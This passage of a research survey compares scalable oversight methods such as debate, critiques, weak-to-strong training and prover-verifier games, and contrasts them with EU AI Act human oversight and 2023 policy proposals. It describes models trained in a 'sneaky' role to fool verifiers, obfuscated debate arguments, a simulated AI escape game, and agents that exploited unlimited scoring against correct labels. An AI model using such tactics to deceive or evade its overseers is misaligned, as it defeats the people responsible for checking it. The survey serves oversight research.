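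How an AI system presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate. People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%), and giving them those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, accuracy reached 91.3%, though some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds.

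Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing raters opposing cases from two AI systems, as in a one-round debate, neither misled nor helped them. So the officer might do better seeing the two passages side by side than being told that the report counts something twice. But this benefit may not last, because the quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy once they had more practice. By then, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

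### Splitting the work into parts

An officer who can't check 100 pages may still be able to check ten statements. Two proposals from 2018 build on this idea by splitting hard tasks into smaller ones. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving smaller questions to copies of a model and combining the results. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of it on harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, people first train assistants for small evaluation tasks they can judge themselves, such as checking whether a cost in the report matches its source. They then use those assistants to evaluate larger pieces of work, such as a chapter, and train the next assistants on the results.

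Suppose the report makes 1,000 statements and a person can check ten things at a time. Checking everything takes 111 sessions: 100 for the statements, ten to combine those results and one to combine the ten. If each session is right 99% of the time and the conclusion depends on every one, the conclusion is right only about 33% of the time. A debate would follow one path through three of those checks, which would all be right about 97% of the time, although the debaters would choose the path. Splitting the work therefore depends more than debate does on keeping small errors from building up.

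It also relies on somebody asking the right smaller questions. Pages 41 and 63 are each correct on their own, so a page-by-page check would pass both. Bowkis and colleagues see a similar weakness in using recursive reward modelling for safety research, because it has no good way to combine findings whose errors are related.

Evidence for these methods is thin. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites a 2024 result that supervising each step of a model's mathematical reasoning can work better than supervising only the outcome. That supports checking parts, but it doesn't test whether people can put the parts back together. McAleese and colleagues called their critic models only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and didn't know when a second step would be appropriate or whether critiques would work for it. Bodkin and colleagues searched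 for scalable oversight in production and found no documented case of either method.

### Written principles and an AI rater

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 version of RLAIF, gives the AI rater written principles to apply. Instead of having people rate every draft, the council could write rules once, such as "give a source for every cost" and "count no benefit twice".

This requires people to know in advance what they want, whereas a judge in a debate can respond to an objection that nobody foresaw. The rater also has to notice when a draft breaks a rule. The rule against double counting is no use if the rater doesn't connect page 41 with page 63. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but were biased by the order of the answers and tended to favour long answers and answers they had written themselves.

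People still do much of the work behind AI ratings. The original version of constitutional AI began with a round of ordinary RLHF. Jain and colleagues write that developers still use human input to train AI raters and human judgements to evaluate them. The researchers also expect people to remain necessary because human values change and because a model can't work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

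Constitutional AI has the clearest record of commercial use among the methods in this section, since Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. The method makes ratings cheaper and more consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the AI rater can judge work that people can't or withstand judge hacking.

### Training a strong model on weaker labels

The officer could instead mark several hundred shorter reports as sound or unsound, making some mistakes. Developers would train a strong model on those marks and then ask it about the flood report. They would hope that the model can already detect double counting and that training on the marks only teaches it what people are asking for. If so, it could give better answers than the officer.

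Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the officer's place. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A strong model that reaches 75% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered 15 points, or 0.5 of the gap. One that reaches 84% has recovered 0.8 of the gap but still gets 16 of every 100 answers wrong.

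When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor on predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF, and no method worked well in every setting.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may have been too easy. GPT-4 had learned from text by people far more capable than its supervisor, GPT-2, so the better answers were already familiar. Future models will probably know human behaviour well, so they may copy people's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds theoretical limits. The weak supervisor must perform well on new cases and have a realistic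 level of confidence, and too much training makes the strong model fit the supervisor's errors.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods recovered 0.68. It trained the strong model first on the labels that the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them.

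The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But on Anthropic's production training system, a method that had recovered 0.78 in the earlier tests improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspects it hadn't drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct labels, which nobody would have for work that people can't judge. On the mathematics problems, some agents ignored the weak labels after finding that the most common answer to a problem was often right.

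Unlike debate, a model trained on weak labels gives the officer an answer with no argument to check. Trusting that answer means predicting how the training will carry over to harder work, and Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can test this directly on tasks that people judge badly.

### Answers that a weak checker can follow

A prover-verifier game changes how the report is written. Ideally, the report would list every saving once, in one place, so that a much smaller model could check the total. The hope is that the officer could then check it too.

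Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. They repeated two steps:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

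Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover's training used no human ratings. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones. Anyone who trains a model this way also makes it better at misleading people, and has to be sure that the system in use is playing the helpful role.

When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correctness, it solved more problems than the model from the game, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. The model from the game was still more accurate than it had been at the start of training. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap in accuracy between the two models a "legibility tax".

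The game needs correct answers for training, whereas debate needs only the judge's verdicts. This seriously limits the game's use for flood reports, which have no answer key, unless clear writing learned in mathematics carries over to them. Kirchner and colleagues presented the game as a promising candidate for scalable oversight and left training without an answer key to later work. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler way to make answers easier to check, requiring short numbered steps without retraining the judge, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

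### When the overseen system pulls ahead

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability widens between an overseer and the system it oversees. They had AI models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and rated the models on the Elo scale from chess. On this scale, a player g points behind has a 1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)) chance of winning, so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

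General ability and skill at a particular game need not rise together. The researchers took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and estimated how skill in each role changed with it. They then calculated the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
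| Mafia | Help a group identify its one secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The figure for debate shows almost no benefit from the debate at that gap, because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. Guessing almost never wins the other games, so debate looks far better by comparison. More encouragingly, on the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On one of the other three sets, the ability of judges and debaters made little difference.

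These figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally able, and each side's skill at the game rises point for point with its general ability. One step of oversight succeeds 9% of the time against a system 800 points ahead. Two steps of 400 points succeed 25% of the time, and four steps of 200 points succeed 33% of the time. The chance falls again with five or more steps, because every step has to succeed.

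Engels and colleagues assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line beyond the models they tested, that Chatbot Arena ratings measure general ability, that the steps don't affect one another, and that the two debaters really oppose each other. They also told models to deceive instead of training them to. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and they don't apply directly to critiques, constitutional AI or prover-verifier games, which the study didn't test.

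### The methods compared

| Method | Who judges | Help the judge gets | What must be true | Best current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A person or weaker model | Opposing arguments | The honest side can expose a lie in terms the judge understands | Kenton and colleagues: better answers, if developers limit the critic |
| AI critiques | A person | A list of possible faults | The critic reports the real faults, and the judge can reject invented ones | Kim and colleagues: 82–86% of AI criticisms correct |
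| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | A person with AI assistants | Smaller questions and their answers | The work splits into parts, and errors don't build up when people combine them | Little direct evidence; Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it can combine related findings |
| Constitutional AI | An AI model | Written principles | The principles cover the case, and the rater notices when an answer breaks them | In commercial use, but AI raters have known biases |
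| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker model or person, during training only | None | The strong model already has the knowledge and doesn't copy its supervisor's errors | Wen and colleagues: 0.97 of the gap on small models, no clear gain in production |
| Prover-verifier games | A small model in training, then a person | An answer written to be easy to check | Training has correct answers, and what a small model can check, people can too | Kirchner and colleagues: people judged helpful solutions better and sneaky ones worse |

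## "Human oversight" in law and oversight in AI research

The "human oversight" that laws require differs from scalable oversight. Policy discussions in 2023 often treated the two as the same, although solving one problem can leave the other unsolved.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal version is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

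- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The company that develops a system must build in these abilities or identify measures for its customers to take. Article 26(2) separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

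A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the likely uses.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who rubber-stamps a system's outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and that a person who can step in when needed may protect people better than one who formally approves every decision. Similarly, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output.

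Article 14's wording on automation bias is weaker. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but people who are aware of a bias can still be influenced by it.

### From the 2023 draft to December 2027

When the Act was still a proposal, Walter (2023) objected in a policy brief that it ignored human error in supervising AI. Walter also recommended relying on human overseers only where evidence showed that they prevented harm. The objection was too strong, since the draft already mentioned automation bias. But neither the draft nor the current version of Article 14 requires anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes.

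A commentary in The Parliament Magazine called for compulsory tests of oversight. It described the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, so the driver had the power to take control but no time to do so.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

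| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered through product safety law, such as those in toys or lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The regulation attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of June 2026 confirms the main dates. Because Article 14 does not apply yet, evidence about how well it might work has to come from experiments and older rules.

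### Four differences

| | Human oversight in law | Scalable oversight in research |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | While a system is in use | Mostly during training |
| What people oversee | A particular decision or system | A model's answers across many questions |
| What it gives the overseer | Power to override or stop the system | A way to find out whether an answer is right |
| Who is responsible | The developer and the organisation using the system, by law | The developer, usually by choice |

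The two kinds of oversight overlap somewhat. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, debates would continue after training, and Article 14 calls for overseers who can both understand a system and stop it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that when a system is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This resembles consultancy more than debate.

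*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) shows how the legal and research ideas of oversight are related. Its conditions for effective oversight include causal power (the ability to change what the system does) and epistemic access (enough knowledge to see when a change is needed). A law can provide causal power by requiring an override button and a manager who lets the official use it. A law can also require epistemic access, but someone still has to work out how to provide it.

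### A benefits officer and a laboratory

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch tool that makes recommendations to benefits caseworkers. Officially, the caseworker has the final say. But a caseworker who believes the software simply applies the law may approve a mistaken recommendation, and someone entitled to benefits could be refused them.

Suppose a similar system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 100 wrong. An officer catches 40 of the mistakes but also overrides 5% of the 900 correct recommendations. The officer has fixed 40 decisions and made 45 others wrong, so 105 people receive the wrong decision instead of 100. This officer needs a better way to tell which recommendations are wrong, rather than more power to override the system.

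Suppose a laboratory is training a model to propose chemical processes. Staff score its answers, but they can't tell whether the most advanced ones would work. They can change any score or stop the training at any time, but if they don't know which scores are wrong, they can't reliably correct them, and the model learns to produce whatever they mistakenly approve. Article 14 doesn't address this problem, because it concerns oversight of high-risk systems in use.

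Debate might help the laboratory, at least if the arguments depended on points its chemists could check. But the benefits officer would still be necessary even if the model were better trained, because an applicant may bring a payslip that the system has never seen, and somebody needs the authority to change the decision.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, doubts that officers like this one can do what the law expects. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and made an argument in four steps:

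1. The policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively.
2. Evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so a government agency may adopt it without dealing with the flaws.
4. When the system causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can shift the blame to the person who was supposed to be checking.

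Human oversight is difficult partly because checking is a different job from deciding. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they do worst. Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, says overseers also often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that an overseer under Article 14 could become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

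Later experiments mostly support Green's doubts about people's ability to oversee algorithms. European Commission researchers had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. In a summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

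The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

Other results suggest that the problem varies with the people involved and the help they receive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often participants abandoned their first answer to follow incorrect AI advice. The rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% at West Point, the US military academy. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), explanations about fairness led people to make fairer parole decisions with AI help.

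### Replies to Green

One reply to Green is that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so oversight that doesn't work should fail to comply. The strength of this reply depends on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the benefits officer has an override button and has attended a training course. An experiment could put known mistakes among the officer's cases and count how many the officer catches, and only this kind of test would provide evidence against Green's second step.

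Another reply is that organisations can design the work better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways, such as having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, asking them to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. There is good evidence for the first. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 study in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI, although participants preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it.

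Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system. Banks (2026) similarly finds in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for judges who review each output alone.

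These proposals don't require removing the officer. Even if individual review is a poor way to find a system's general faults, it may still be the quickest way to correct a mistake that an applicant points out. Green's argument is strongest against treating the officer as a reason to approve a system that the agency could not otherwise justify.

### When the system is usually right

A system that is right most of the time is especially hard to oversee, because agreeing with it usually gives the right answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered correctly 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

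In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to the AI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit. The arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong, where an overseer is most needed. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

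People had much more time in the second study. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting GPT-4's answer every time | 75% |
| Research after reading GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| Research with GPT-4's answer and its list of points | 73% |
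| Research without any AI help (10 people) | 73% |

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one detail of the answer may have taken that as support for its conclusion. The list may have failed partly because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to lead non-experts' research in a useful direction.

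Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and a model did better together than either did alone. On the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may simply have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. A benefits officer might keep an advantage for longer, but only on matters missing from the system's records, such as what an applicant says in an interview.

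### What debate could add, and the time it would take

An AI opponent could make the officer's legal duty easier by showing where to look. Suppose a claim has to meet ten conditions, and the system has made a mistake about one of them. An officer who checks one condition at random has a 10% chance of finding the mistake. If the AI opponent points to the right condition, the officer can find the mistake with one check.

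Checking all ten would also work if the officer never made a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues show that each extra check gives a reviewer another chance to reject something true. If the officer gets each check right 98% of the time, a correct recommendation will pass all ten only about 82% of the time. Smaller checks can still be better than one large one if they are easier for a tired person with limited time. Zhang and colleagues worked out the conditions mathematically but tested their method only with AI models in place of people.

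The time required depends on the kind of help. For an officer who receives 40 recommendations a day:

| Kind of review | Time per case | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 150-word AI critique | About 40 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| Discussing the case with an AI, as in Recchia and colleagues' first study | 7 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Researching the answer, as in their second study | 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |

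The first row assumes a reading speed of about 225 words a minute and leaves out the time needed to check whether the critique is true. Even so, short critiques look like the most practical option. Kenton and colleagues used a 150-word limit when training AI critics, and Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement provided nearly all of debate's benefit. Both studies used AI judges, however, so their results don't show that a benefits officer would gain as much.

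The agency could reserve the longer reviews for cases where a mistake would do the most harm. If the system recommends refusing 8 of the 40 claims, spending 20 minutes on each refusal would take 2 hours 40 minutes. The officer would miss more of the mistaken approvals, but those are less likely to leave someone without money for food or rent. Using the AI critic to select the cases for longer review would save more time, but the officer would then depend on the critic to detect the mistakes.

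The order in which an officer reviews a file may matter as much as the time spent on it. An officer who sees "refuse" at the top already has a reason to trust the arguments for refusal. The agency could instead show the arguments for both decisions, ask for the officer's judgement, and only then reveal the system's recommendation. This would reduce the recommendation's influence, although an officer who could guess it might still be biased. It would also require the officer to consider every case properly, so the agency would lose much of the time it had hoped AI would save.

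## What policy proposals of 2023 asked of oversight research

A benefits agency can change how its officers review an AI system's recommendations, but it has little say in how the developer trained the system. In 2023, AI companies, researchers, campaigners and governments proposed policies for developers. These proposals treated oversight research as a field to fund, a condition that a company must meet before it builds or releases a model, or evidence to show a regulator.

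Funding for debate might be a grant to test the method on human judges. A condition might bar a company from releasing a model until its debates had met some standard. Officials might also use debate results as evidence, weighing them along with everything else they knew. A grant makes sense even if debate turns out not to work, but a release condition that relies on debate protects people only if the method works.

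When most of the 2023 proposals appeared, there was little evidence that debate helped human judges. Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit in 2022, and Michael and colleagues did not report their more encouraging results until November 2023.

### What the laboratories planned

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, listed "versions of AI-AI debate" among the methods of scalable oversight Anthropic was studying. It said people might fail to supervise a model because they didn't know enough, because the model fooled them, or because judging its answers took more effort than they could spend on each one. Anthropic proposed having AI systems help with the supervision, so that a small amount of careful human judgement would be more effective. It thought this might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities while keeping them safe, but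 said much work remained.

Anthropic also used debate to justify building large models. It argued that debate and constitutional AI "can only work on large models", so a company needed such models to study these methods. It admitted that building them could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. The argument was reasonable in 2023, when the best models could barely debate a short story, but it is weaker now. Wells and colleagues ran their 2026 training experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model anyone can download.

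OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) followed in July. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence in four years, or by mid-2027, as Leike put it in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to expand the work. To make the first such system safe, it planned to:

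1. train it with the help of AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, and study how this training carries over to tasks that people can't supervise
2. search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model
3. train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether these checks catch them.

OpenAI called the help with evaluation "scalable oversight" but didn't mention debate. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which was a fixed amount. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it would have owed the work 20 units, even if its total later grew to 1,000 and those 20 became 2% of it.

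The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called OpenAI's commitment real and meaningful, but was deeply sceptical of the plan and couldn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues developed a related worry, that an automated researcher produces the kind of work people judge badly. The team would therefore need good oversight methods before it could trust the system meant to invent them.

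In September, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. The policy covers security, testing and release in detail, but does not mention debate or scalable oversight.

### Bowman's debate agenda

The fullest account of debate from 2023 is a talk by Bowman (2023), *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, about work at New York University and Anthropic. The main project was debate between AI systems with a human judge. The aim was to get reliable answers to factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, even if the method left many questions unanswered.

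In this version, the judge chooses between two answers and says how confident they are. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater defending A receives a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. The debaters must support factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or a program the judge can run. The judge can stay at 50% if neither side makes a satisfactory case, even when one side has clearly argued better.

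That last rule makes the method less dependent on the idea that one line of argument can settle a question. Bowman wanted the argument itself to fully convince the judge, with the opponent there to catch anything the judge had missed. The judge isn't meant to infer that Alice is right because Bob ran out of objections. As a result, the method can't handle a question whose simplest correct argument is too complex for any judge, which is the case Irving and colleagues had designed debate to solve.

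Bowman's evidence was promising but limited. It came mainly from Michael and colleagues' study, in which human judges got 84% of debates right. After months of practice, they still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman saw no easy way to improve on this.

In an early experiment with AI debaters based on Claude 2, the AI judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training, according to slides Bowman showed. The debaters improved by about 100 Elo points, enough to beat their earlier selves roughly 64% of the time. But the researchers were also training the judge, so the judge's improvement may not be due to better debating. Radhakrishnan reported no significant gain from training the debaters in the project.

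A listener asked why the team didn't copy peer review, in which authors defend what they believe and reviewers look for faults. Bowman replied that nobody should assume a model will choose the side it has the best evidence for. In that respect, the situation is more like a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

Bowman also named two assumptions that nobody had tested well. The first was that judges trained on subjects with known answers would still be reliable in the much harder and stranger subjects where the plan would depend on them. The second was that enough training could remove any blind spots people might have. Bowman was surprised at how little research there was on this question, which seemed to fall between established scientific fields.

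### What others asked of governments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. In April, its *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) made seven recommendations to governments, including compulsory audits by outsiders, legal liability for harm and more money for safety research. It called for research on alignment, on reliability in unexpected conditions, and on explaining how models reach their answers. Two of its aims were to enable operators to evaluate a system's performance and to provide explanations that would help people decide whether to trust a system's output. These aims are close to those of scalable oversight and debate, although the paper named neither.

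Other proposals focused on the power to inspect AI systems and stop them. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, set safety standards and require independent audits. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the same subcommittee alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei asked for a system of testing and auditing, and for money to develop better ways of measuring what models can do.

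That month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report these models, and powers to enforce the standards. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, and keep watching for problems afterwards.

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues listed "oversight and honesty" among unsolved research problems, because more capable systems are better at exploiting weak oversight, for example by producing false but convincing output. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

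At the end of October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report on their training, security and safety tests. Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. In their declaration, they listed "appropriate human oversight" among many issues to address and promised to support an international network of safety research.

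| Document or event (2023) | What it named | Main role for oversight research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Core views*, March | Scalable oversight and debate | Research to fund |
| *Policymaking in the Pause*, April | Neither; alignment, reliability and explanation | Research to fund, alongside conditions for release |
| Senate testimony, May and July | Testing, audits and licences | Condition and evidence |
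| OpenAI's Superalignment plan, July | Scalable oversight | Research to fund |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July | Risk assessment and outside scrutiny | Condition and evidence |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September | Neither; safety tests and an "affirmative case" | Condition |
| *Managing AI Risks*, October | Oversight research in general | Research to fund |
| US executive order, October | Safety tests and reports | Evidence |
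| Bletchley declaration, November | Human oversight in general | Research to fund |
| Bowman's talk, December | Scalable oversight and debate | Research |

Anthropic and Bowman mentioned debate by name, but they were describing their own research. People who wanted rules mostly asked for tests, audits and risk assessments, which a government could require without choosing among training methods. Such tests can show that a model can help someone make a weapon, but they are less useful for checking whether its answers are right when the examiners can't judge that themselves.

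### Paying for research

The Future of Life Institute argued that companies left to themselves spend too little on safety. It cited nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 and an estimate that about 100 people worldwide were working full time on making AI safe, though it acknowledged that the estimate was probably too low. It recommended that if governments set up national AI laboratories, at least a quarter of the resources should go to technical safety projects.

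Debate research had already received public money. The US National Science Foundation, along with charities and technology companies, helped fund the New York University work that Bowman presented.

Funding is the easiest role to defend because the research can be useful even if the method fails. Anthropic explained this with three scenarios. If safety is easy, the research helps make useful systems. If it is hard but possible, the research may prevent a catastrophe. If it is practically impossible, failed attempts are evidence for stopping. A government that paid for a thorough test of debate and got a negative result would learn that it should not let companies depend on debate.

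*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) raises an objection even to funding: a method for supervising very capable systems also helps companies build systems that people can't reliably monitor. It warns against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net gain in safety. Debate is open to this charge. Kenton and colleagues' main result was that debate training made a model better at mathematics, which any company would want for commercial reasons. The case for calling this work safety research depends on their other finding, that the judge stayed reliable for longer.

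Promises of funding can also lapse. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team had already published its experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation. Work on automated researchers continued at Anthropic, whose AI agents worked on weak-to-strong generalisation in 2026.

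The UK's AI Security Institute has taken up some of the questions that Bowman raised. Its Alignment Project funds outside researchers, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda asks them to study how human supervisors go wrong and how to correct for it. One set of questions concerns ordinary features of judging:

- whether to give more weight to confident judges
- whether judges should discuss a case before they decide
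- how much time they should spend on each case
- what they should ask the model
- whether AI models show signs of trustworthiness like those that people pick up from a human expert's tone.

Carro and colleagues have since provided partial answers to the first two, in favour of weighting by confidence but not of discussion.

AISI also wants researchers to try the newer debate protocols on people. Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination to deal with ambiguous arguments, but later experiments with human debaters, such as Michael and colleagues', left it out. Prover-estimator debate had not been tested empirically when the institute wrote its agenda. Guan and Hou have since trained language models on it, with discouraging results, but that doesn't show how human debaters and judges would handle it. The agenda also suggests making small changes to a debate's inputs to see whether the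 outcome changes, since the theory assumes it mostly won't.

In an online comment, Irving wrote that scalable oversight experiments since the original work had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. If a skilled liar could win 2% of debates with such an argument, a study of 100 debates would contain two such wins on average and have a 13% chance of containing none. Researchers who saw two might easily blame a careless judge. Larger studies would help, as would questions chosen to make obfuscation easy. Irving hoped to see more experiments with people and more data sets of such questions.

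By July 2026, an international list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus, included debate. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. In it, Casper and Mindermann call for better debate protocols and for oversight that still works when people make systematic errors. They add that such methods might not scale to superhuman systems, and they describe the document as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

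Their main concern had changed since 2023. AI companies now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems internally, including in safety tests, and nobody has verified that the supervising systems are aligned. A company may therefore find it hard to understand its own safety process. Researchers had proposed AI assistance as a remedy for weak human supervision, but by 2026 the AI assistants also needed to be checked.

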